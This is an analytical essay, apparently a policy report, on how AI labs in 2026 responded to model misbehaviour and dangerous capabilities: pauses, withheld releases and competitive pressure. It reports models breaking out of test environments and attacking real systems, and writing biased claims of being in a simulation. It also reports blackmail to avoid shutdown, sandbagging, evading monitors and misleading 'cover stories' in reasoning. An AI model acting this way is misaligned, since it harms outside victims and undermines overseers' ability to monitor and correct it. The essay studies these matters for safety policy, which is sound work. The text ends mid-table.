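A day earlier, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2. By contrast, the company wrote in the system card that it did not think this model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that it thought the model was not close to replacing its research staff. METR (2026) had tested an early version and also thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR made those observations by 23 September, almost seven weeks before the card came out and before METR had finished its larger investigation.

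The two statements are compatible. The system card assesses one model, while the doubling is a change in the pace of progress from one model to the next. The policy also lets Anthropic count progress it expects but has not yet seen. A company could therefore meet the threshold even if none of its existing models could replace a single research team. Mowshowitz was not persuaded by the card, and titled his discussion of its autonomy section "We Are Being Gaslit Here".

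A good reason to let expectations count is that benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them. A company that waited for several generations of results would recognise the acceleration only when it was well under way. Acting on a forecast avoids that delay, but outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. METR listed forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic's redactions prevented it from describing, and Anthropic has not disclosed which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

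## What evidence of misbehaviour would make a lab stop or add safeguards?

Misbehaviour is harder to interpret than a passed capability test, which shows at least that the model can do the task. Suppose a model attacks a real company's computers during a hacking exercise. A bug may have given it unintended internet access, it may have mistaken the company for part of the exercise, or the evaluators may have set a problem with no legitimate solution. Or the model may be willing to harm outsiders to achieve its goal, and would do so again where more is at stake. A developer can fix a bug or a bad test fairly quickly, but a model knowingly harming outsiders is a reason to stop training it.

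The word "misalignment" covers very different kinds of misbehaviour. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from a Washington think tank, applies it both to a chatbot that advises someone to walk to a car wash and to one that lies because lying serves a deeper goal. Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds mostly avoid this ambiguity by describing what a model can do rather than how it behaves. Neither company's policy specifies how serious or frequent misbehaviour must be before training stops, so when their models attacked real systems in 2026, both had to decide case by case.

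### How far one incident should move an estimate

In an example with invented numbers, a manager thinks there is a 1% chance that a new model is dangerously misaligned. The model then causes an incident that is five times as likely with a dangerously misaligned model as with an ordinary one. If half of dangerous models and a tenth of ordinary ones would cause it, then among 10,000 such models, it would happen with 50 of the 100 dangerous ones and 990 of the 9,900 ordinary ones. The chance that the manager's model is dangerous is now 50 in 1,040, or about 4.8%.

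If dangerous misalignment leads to catastrophe one time in ten, the estimated risk of catastrophe has risen from 0.1% to about 0.5%. In the earlier break-even example, a $1 billion safeguard was worth its cost to society if the risk was above 0.02%, and to the company if it was above 4%. Society should therefore have wanted the safeguard even before the incident, and the company still wouldn't buy it afterwards. However, the incident raises the amount each should be willing to spend.

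| | Before the incident | After the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of dangerous misalignment | 1% | 4.8% |
| Risk of catastrophe | 0.1% | 0.48% |
| Most that society should pay to halve the risk of a $10 trillion loss | $5 billion | $24 billion |
| Most that a company with $50 billion at stake would pay | $25 million | $120 million |

An incident like this should lead a purely self-interested company to buy better monitoring and perhaps accept a short pause, but not to give up a major model. The risk would reach 4% only if the manager believed the model was 40% likely to be dangerous. Justifying that belief would take an incident about 66 times as likely with a dangerous model as with an ordinary one.

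People will disagree most about the factor of five. Someone who blames the incident on a badly built test thinks an ordinary model would have done the same thing. On that view, the factor is close to one and the incident is almost no evidence of dangerous misalignment. Repeating the test doesn't settle this, because the same flaw could explain the misbehaviour every time. So if a model misbehaves in nine runs, the manager can't multiply by five nine times, which would make dangerous misalignment virtually certain.

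The runs also use the same model. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that probably either all of a model's copies are scheming against their developer or none are. A scheming model hides its real aims while it works towards them. Catching one scheming copy would therefore give a company reason to suspect every other copy it is running, whereas a company that catches one human spy can still trust most of its staff.

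### From staged scenarios to causes

Misbehaviour in contrived demonstrations should be the least persuasive evidence. In July 2026, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues published experiments in which models acting as agents secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. A year earlier, models in the same line of research blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Researchers design such scenarios to draw out bad behaviour, which helps them discover what can go wrong, but it also means that an ordinary model may fail almost as often as a dangerous one.

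Repeated behaviour in a standard test is stronger evidence because it rules out a fluke. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately left on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate of such runs in that test was probably between 11% and 35%. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions in all, two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest by Anthropic's models, mainly Mythos 5.

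The test itself could still cause a high rate of misbehaviour, so it helps to give several models the same test, as Anthropic did in an assessment published on 9 September. In a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Since the exercise was the same, the difference must come from the models, but it may not reflect better values. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the newer models' better conduct.

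Harm to real systems should count for more, especially when nobody set out to provoke it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Axios reported that researchers later found agents had built their own message board. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own transcripts and on 30 July reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems. In August it found a fourth, which had happened in January.

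These cases fall between a test and real use, because the models were taking part in security tests but the victims were real. In Anthropic's four incidents, an outside partner had built the exercises, the instructions stated there was no internet access, and a mistake in the setup had left a connection open. Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told the model to hack anything. It later widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. That is fairly reassuring about how often such attacks happen, but less so about how often they would happen if more models had the opportunity.

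Evidence about why a model misbehaved is the most informative, because it can distinguish a confused model from a reckless or scheming one. Anthropic's researchers reran the company's incidents from particular points, changed what the model could see, and checked whether it behaved differently. They also questioned the models and examined their internal activity.

| Model | What it did | What the follow-up found |
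|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed | It carried on when researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| Unreleased research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real | It carried on in most reruns, so stopping may have been luck |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | It attacked significantly less often when clues showed that nobody had authorised the attack |

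Clearer instructions about permitted targets would probably have helped with Opus 4.7 but might have done little for Mythos 5, a difference that a count of attacks would not show. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, but separate copies that saw the same evidence without the earlier history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Mythos 5 was also more likely to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Measurements of its internal activity weakly suggested that it was sometimes less sure that it was in a simulation than it claimed.

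Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It found no aims beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between copies and no attempt to hide evidence. An observer should therefore become considerably more worried about models that do harm to finish a job, and only slightly more worried about those with secret long-term plans. Redwood Research reached a similar view of the OpenAI case. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Redwood described the agents as seeking a high score instead of carrying out a longer-term scheme.

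A training experiment supports that reading. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own practice environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tried to get around safety monitoring. The model before that training and several of Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly. This suggests that cheating in training can produce this kind of recklessness, although the company could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning in Mythos 5.

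### What the companies paused

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped all work on its research computers in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then decided, workload by workload, what could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August.

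Misbehaviour wasn't OpenAI's only reason for adding safeguards. It had also found early signs that Astra might be Critical for cyberattack, and it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But OpenAI didn't decide that Astra might have reached that level until 7 August, so the restrictions it imposed straight after the Hugging Face incident are the clearest case of a company stopping work because of what its models had done. Fortune reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety. By then, staged demonstrations of AI models attempting blackmail had been public for about a year.

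On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models after the incidents, briefly paused its internal ones, and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks. Most of this work had resumed by the time it disclosed this. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reported the company's statement that it had used the time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolation of its test environments.

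The new monitor blocks escape attempts before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic had to modify the version it uses in training to avoid rewarding models for evading it. A company that simply penalises whatever its monitor catches may end up with a model that misbehaves in ways the monitor can't detect.

On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Some of the actions happened in internal use, so the design of hacking exercises cannot easily explain all the misbehaviour.

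Both companies now have fairly clear triggers for stopping a single run. At OpenAI, anyone who wants to continue after a top-priority alarm must make the case for doing so. Neither company has a comparable rule for a whole model, such as a rate of serious misbehaviour above which it would withdraw the model or retrain it from an earlier point. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

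In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back Mythos Preview's training by three days because the model had begun to misbehave in small ways. It was addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding too many caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. The rollback removed the behaviour. A company can much more easily follow a rule about when to intervene if it can act this early.

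### Would catching an escape be enough?

In 2024, Shlegeris argued that a developer might keep using an AI even after catching it trying to escape. He imagined a company that relies on AI systems for most of its research and whose monitors catch one of them making such an attempt. Some staff want to shut the model down. Others reply that models do strange things for mundane reasons, that this happened once in a vast number of runs, and that engineers can train the behaviour away. A shutdown would also halt most of the company's research while a rival catches up. The worried staff have only one transcript, which doesn't prove why the model tried to escape, so the company fixes the immediate problem and keeps using the model.

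Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* says the simplest and most obvious response to a model caught trying to escape is to stop deploying it, and acknowledges that readers may find this "an absurdly weak lab ask". A later Redwood essay, *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*, plans for developers who knowingly keep using scheming models. It says such a developer might at least devote a far larger share of its resources to reducing the danger.

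The events of 2026 support part of this argument, since innocent explanations did appear, including one from Anthropic. On 30 July, it described its incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September, it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that it had also written to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Anthropic later walked that letter back.

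Both companies also kept their models. At the end of August, selected partners still had access to Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards, and Anthropic was still writing the security practices it wanted them to follow.

However, both companies interrupted valuable work over evidence of recklessness, without any proof of scheming, which is more than a pessimistic reader of Shlegeris would have predicted. Both were reportedly preparing to go public at the time. OpenAI also held back its largest run to gather evidence about the model's behaviour, when it could have just repaired the test environment.

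But the conditions were easier than the ones he imagined. Pausing some kinds of training for a few weeks is a much smaller loss than shutting down the systems that do most of a company's research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. As that share rises, withdrawing a model will disrupt more research, so the people deciding whether an incident justifies it will have more to lose. The pauses are good evidence that misbehaviour can trigger temporary safeguards, but very little evidence that it would trigger a shutdown.

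### Why Anthropic's rating rose to "low"

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from "very low" to "low". According to the security commentary on the report, the main reason was the models' cyber capability, which makes any misalignment more dangerous. Anthropic acknowledged that the evidence could plausibly support "very low". The new rating was not based on Anthropic's own incidents that summer. The report covered the period to 15 July, two weeks before Anthropic disclosed the first of them, and the company had not yet reviewed the transcripts from the UK tests.

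The argument behind the rating covers eight ways in which a model inside a powerful organisation could contribute to a later catastrophe. They include quietly doing poor work on safety research, planting flaws in code or training data to help a later misaligned model, and copying itself to outside computers. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic estimates the danger by multiplying the chance that a kind of misalignment exists, its expected harm, and the chance that safeguards fail to prevent that harm.

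For misalignment that Anthropic has already seen, its argument depends on the harm being small and the safeguards working. Anthropic has only modest confidence in its safeguards against severe misalignment that nobody has noticed and that affects the model's behaviour everywhere, so its argument there depends on such misalignment being very unlikely.

Much of this depends on the claim that the models probably can't misbehave in secret. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its case the possibility that the models are better at acting covertly than the company believes. If they are, Anthropic would see a clean record whether a model was safe or dangerous. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic was also less sure of its earlier argument that severe misalignment probably wouldn't arise unless someone trained for it, and would be obvious if it did.

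Anthropic also argues that a misaligned model would probably have to try several times and that its monitors would catch at least one attempt. The strength of that argument depends on where the attempts happen. Anthropic checked a quarter of consequential actions taken through the common coding agents. If a model made five separate attempts there, and the monitor recognised every one it saw, the chance of catching at least one would be about 76%. For the internal traffic that Anthropic sampled at 0.2%, the chance would be about 1%.

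A lab may also fail to recognise misbehaviour. When Anthropic tried its newer after-the-fact monitors on the summer's incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated. Monitors that block actions in real time caught such behaviour reliably. The company's pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. These findings came after the August rating and weaken the two claims it most depends on: that misalignment would be visible and that monitors would stop it.

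METR reviewed the argument on 20 October. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low. An outside group's agreement is some evidence of low risk, particularly since Anthropic had the power to veto the review but made no redactions. However, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal version of the report. Reviewers who rely only on that report can find gaps in its reasoning, but they can't discover misbehaviour that Anthropic overlooked.

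METR's separate investigation of the four incidents has a better chance of doing so. Under an agreement that Anthropic announced in September, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended.

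## What have labs done when they judged a model too dangerous?

Besides pausing after the summer's incidents, in which models had already done harm, companies held models back three times in 2026 because of harm the models might do. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April, OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August, and Anthropic delayed models at several stages in November. The public could use a model at least as capable as the one held back, with extra safeguards, nine weeks after the first decision and 27 days after the second. The third case was still unresolved in early December.

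### Claude Mythos Preview

Early in training, Anthropic saw signs that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. Before letting staff use it widely, the company spent 24 hours reviewing the alignment of an early version, its first such review, because it feared the model might damage internal systems. Staff began using the model on 24 February, and tests showed a large jump in its ability to attack computers. Anthropic reported in the system card that the model could, without human help, find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and browsers.

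Outside evaluators also found a jump in cyber capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Mythos Preview completed one of these attacks in three of ten attempts, and no other model had ever completed it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

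Most of those benchmarks measure exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI was much less sure that the model was a big advance in finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 prominent organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, a heavily audited code library that several AI scanners had reportedly already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

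This mixed result still supports restricting the model. An attacker has to find a flaw and then exploit it. If older models were already good at finding flaws, the scarce skill was exploiting them, and Mythos Preview was clearly better at that than the older models.

On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would give Mythos Preview only to a small number of partners for cyber defence, in a programme called Project Glasswing. A footnote in the system card states that the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction. The policy has no threshold for cyberattack, and Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from the model was low.

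Anthropic's first safeguard was the short list of customers. For the general public, it relied on filters. On 9 June it released Fable 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described it as a version of Mythos that would not carry out cybersecurity tasks. Questions about cybersecurity or biology went to the older Opus 4.8. On a benchmark of complete cyber operations that Epoch AI cites, Opus 4.8 succeeded 16.6% of the time, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the new model. As long as the filters worked, the public got less than half of the new model's cyber ability by that measure. CyberScoop quoted Anthropic as admitting that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and sometimes caught harmless requests.

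At Anterola and colleagues' illustrative rate, the nine-week restriction would have avoided about $12 billion in expected harm, or less if attackers could get similar help elsewhere. In mid-May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that third-party tests suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos Preview at finding bugs and writing exploits. Epoch AI thought some comparisons with the standard GPT-5.5 had understated Anthropic's lead, because they used an early version of Mythos Preview or benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

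On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 launched, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Amazon researchers had reported a possible jailbreak that drew information about software vulnerabilities out of Fable 5, and Amazon's chief executive had discussed it with officials that day. Commerce Department agencies had tested Fable 5 and approved its launch only days earlier.

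Anthropic argued that rival models, including OpenAI's, could do the same thing, yet the order did not cover them. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said the government should expect other companies' models to have similar abilities. She also said experts widely agree that nobody can fully fix jailbreaks. If she is right about jailbreaks, a government that blocks a model until its filters are perfect will block it permanently.

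The government lifted its restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026) but kept Fable 5 blocked. The model with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if officials trusted user vetting more than filters. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

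Anthropic kept this two-track arrangement when it upgraded both models on 1 September. It released Fable 5.1 to everyone and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Almost five months after the first restriction, Anthropic still did not offer the full cyber ability to the general public.

At launch, it was uncertain how well the filters would hold against determined attackers, and Amazon's finding was an early sign that they could fail. Anthropic had also admitted in April that oversights it discovered late in its evaluation had put it at risk of underestimating what the model could do and overestimating how reliably it could monitor the model's reasoning. It rated the risk from misalignment as very low, though higher than for earlier models. Filters on users' requests do little to reduce that risk,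 and Mythos 5 later attacked outside systems during security tests.

### OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI reached its decision on Astra within days, based on a written policy. In early August 2026, internal tests showed a significant advance in coding and hacking. On 6 August, staff concluded that they could not rule out Critical cyber ability, and OpenAI announced this the next day.

Further tests led OpenAI to designate Astra as Critical on 1 September. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that Astra's training data might have included some of that material, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected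 browser and, separately, went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a machine with a well-protected operating system.

OpenAI acted before it had that result. On 7 August it paused internal work with Astra unless the work met new security requirements, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the weights. On 28 August, four days before it formally called Astra Critical, it restarted the large reinforcement learning run that it had put on hold that summer.

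To guard against criminals, OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks more reliably. In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol, which leaves about four-fifths fewer for classifiers to catch. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts that look risky, and it initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

OpenAI relies on training and monitoring to guard against harmful actions by the model itself. It built a test from the hardest tasks in the exercise behind the Hugging Face incident, in which models could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI also extended its internal monitoring to all outside use of Astra with tools. The monitor pauses or stops a task if it detects possible unauthorised activity by the model.

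These protections also inconvenience honest users. The monitor may interrupt long tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI also acknowledged, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that the limits would prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own weaknesses.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after first announcing it. OpenAI had previously described Astra only as an upcoming model, so outsiders can't tell how much of that time was delay rather than ordinary preparation.

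The most worrying uncertainty was in the safety overview OpenAI published on release day. OpenAI had found that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's monitors read a model's written reasoning, and Astra was better at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

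However, OpenAI said that Astra did these things when researchers told it to, and that in ordinary tests it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. The company also found no sign that Astra was hiding coded messages in innocent-looking text, which suggests that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

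That evidence about how Astra tends to behave is encouraging, but the finding still weakens the argument for release. OpenAI presented monitoring as a second layer of defence in case training had failed. But a model whose training had failed is the one most likely to evade a monitor, so the second layer may be weakest when it is needed. The good test results are also less convincing for a model that can hide its intentions. OpenAI accepts that it needs ways to audit models without relying on their written reasoning.

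### Anthropic's delays in November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed three delays. The company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. It had paused general releases of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. It had also limited internal use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

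Some coverage, such as CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), linked the six weeks to the public release, but Amodei gave that figure for pretraining. The paused releases have to wait for better classifiers, however long that takes.

Amodei's stated reason was inadequate safeguards, whereas a dangerous ability had prompted the two earlier decisions. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". For the next generation of models, he wanted better security and alignment than the company then had. He added that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had caused the pretraining delay, in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reposted on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Rumours had spread over the previous weekend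 that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, the company had not confirmed them and some experts thought they were overblown.

Anthropic is spending the time on security and alignment. It has already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to safety and security work indefinitely, and it is moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. These moves take people away from building the next model, whereas in the spring it mainly reassigned product engineers, many of whom soon went back. It has also given outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture access similar to employees'.

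The pretraining delay will last at least six weeks, and Amodei said he would extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by January. By early December, Anthropic had not announced that it would resume the paused releases.

Nobody outside Anthropic can yet say how much the delay has changed. A LessWrong commenter asked whether the company had just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle if a company used a public statement like this to hide that it was racing ahead. The new evaluators could judge this more reliably than either commenter if their access covers training plans.

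Even a genuine delay may slow progress very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, published by the AI Futures Project, used a forecasting model to estimate that postponing one pretraining run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research carries on. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is a fair test of the delay as a way to slow AI down, but Amodei's stated purpose was to protect the weights better before there were new ones to steal, and the estimate is a poor test of that.

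Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose about 7% when the market opened after the company announced the delay. One morning's trading can't show why they rose, but it suggests that a company can announce a delay of this length without its share price immediately falling.

### A stop or a price?

The three cases compare as follows.

| | Mythos Preview | Astra | Anthropic's November delays |
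|---|---|---|---|
| Main reason | Large jump in ability to exploit software flaws | Could not rule out Critical cyber ability | Classifiers, security and alignment not good enough for stronger models |
| Did a published threshold require action? | No | Yes, once OpenAI treated the model as Critical | Amodei cited a higher internal standard |
| Time held back | Nine weeks, then 19 days offline under the government's order | At most 27 days after the announcement | At least six weeks for pretraining; no fixed end for releases |
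| What the public got | Fable 5, with cyber and biology requests diverted | Astra, with advanced cyber work restricted | Nothing yet |
| Internal use | Began six weeks before the April announcement | Continued where it met new security rules | Limited for one model |

No company permanently abandoned a model in these cases. For Mythos Preview and Astra, judging the model too dangerous determined what the company had to do before selling it and which abilities it would leave out. The closest case is an internal model that Anthropic reportedly does not plan to release, though staff could still use it.

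The written thresholds mattered less than the policies suggest. The longer of the two completed delays was for Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's policy did not require it. Astra crossed the threshold at which OpenAI's framework calls for halting development until adequate safeguards exist, yet it was on sale within four weeks. OpenAI designated the model as Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient in the same post, so the designation caused no delay. OpenAI's earlier admission that it could not rule out the danger had much more effect, which is a practical argument for acting before the evidence is conclusive.

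Requiring costly safeguards before release can be the right policy under the break-even rule, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company's safeguards are enough. Astra's 91.5% refusal rate covers only one of its safeguards. In its announcement, OpenAI did not estimate how much an attacker could still do with all of them in place, so readers have to take the word "sufficiently" on trust.

These cases also don't show what a company would do if it had no adequate safeguard to add. For cyber misuse, developers already had filters and vetted access, and they needed weeks to strengthen them. They have no similarly well-tested protection against a capable model that hides its intentions. Astra's less readable reasoning was a mild version of that problem, and OpenAI released the model while still investigating.

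### Why withholding a model is not enough

Keeping a model off the market prevents customers from misusing it, but the dangers of internal deployment remain. Withholding a model therefore removes at most the share of the risk that comes from outside users. If that share were 30%, a company could give up all the revenue from the model and still leave 70% of the risk in place.

Models can be less protected in internal use than in public use. According to Axios, OpenAI's production safeguards were off during the Hugging Face incident as part of its testing procedure. OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards would have prevented the attack. Developers have to test models without safeguards to learn what the models can do, so isolation and monitoring matter most during those tests.

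Anthropic gave its staff broad access to an early version of Mythos Preview after a 24-hour review, six weeks before it announced that the model was too dangerous for general release. The two decisions are consistent if Anthropic was mainly worried about criminals misusing the model, since its employees are unlikely to attack hospitals or banks. They are harder to reconcile if it was mainly worried about the model's own behaviour, because staff may give a model more access to sensitive systems than any customer would.

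Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely, Axios reported on 24 November 2026 (Mills, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They said that these models were far more capable than the public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

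The sources were anonymous, and two dozen people can't establish how common these views are. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a reporter. But few outsiders have seen the models, and part of the account matches OpenAI's September report that Astra could evade monitoring if told to. The new and more serious allegation is that stronger models do something similar during ordinary internal testing.

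The companies were already debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, according to Mills. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." An internal-only policy would also remove the pressure of preparing a public launch, when a company has to satisfy customers, journalists and sometimes governments. And it would let the company choose who can examine the model. Amazon's researchers could look for a jailbreak in Fable 5 only because they had access to it.

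Limits on internal use therefore respond more directly to the employees' fears than a pause in releases does. Besides restricting one model internally, Anthropic will try a waiting period, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. After training each model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up as AI research became automated, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, several times the effect he expects from the six-week pretraining delay.

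## Should a lab hold back if its competitors will not?

A 14-day waiting period slows only the company that observes it. Its rivals can use the time to catch up, and one with weaker safeguards might then be the first to sell the ability that worried the cautious company. The main argument for continuing with a model that its developer considers dangerous is based on this possibility.

### The argument for carrying on

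The argument has four steps:

1. If one developer stops, its rivals will build a comparable model anyway.
2. They will guard it less well.
3. The developer that stopped will lose influence and the ability to do useful safety research.
4. Stopping therefore raises the total risk.

Anthropic adopted this argument in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral promise to pause. It writes in its policy that if one company paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

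In its February announcement, Anthropic gave a second reason, which is easy to confuse with the first. It wrote that one company might find it impossible to build the strongest safeguards in its old policy alone, and cited RAND's view that Level 5 security is not currently achievable. By itself, that is a reason to delay a model that needs such security, and it supports carrying on only if a delay would let a worse developer take the lead.

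The argument also depends on how a company measures risk. Absolute risk is the total risk a model poses, regardless of what other developers do. Marginal risk is what the model adds to the risk from other models and tools. If a free model already explains how to make a certain toxin, a second model that gives the same explanation has high absolute risk but almost no marginal risk.

### How acceptable additions become an unacceptable total

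Suppose five developers each sell an unguarded model that could help the same attacker, and the chance of an attack is 1% a year. If one developer withdraws its model, the attacker uses another, and the chance stays at 1%. Each developer can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, even though the chance of an attack would fall to zero if all five withdrew their models.

Misalignment is different because each new model adds some risk of its own, even if another company's model has already escaped. But companies can still let the total grow if they judge each addition against the existing risk. For example, if the total starts at 0.5% a year and each developer will release a model that raises the current total by no more than a tenth, the first release could raise it to 0.55% and the second to 0.605%.

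| Developer | Total risk before release | Added risk | Total risk after release |
|---|---|---|---|
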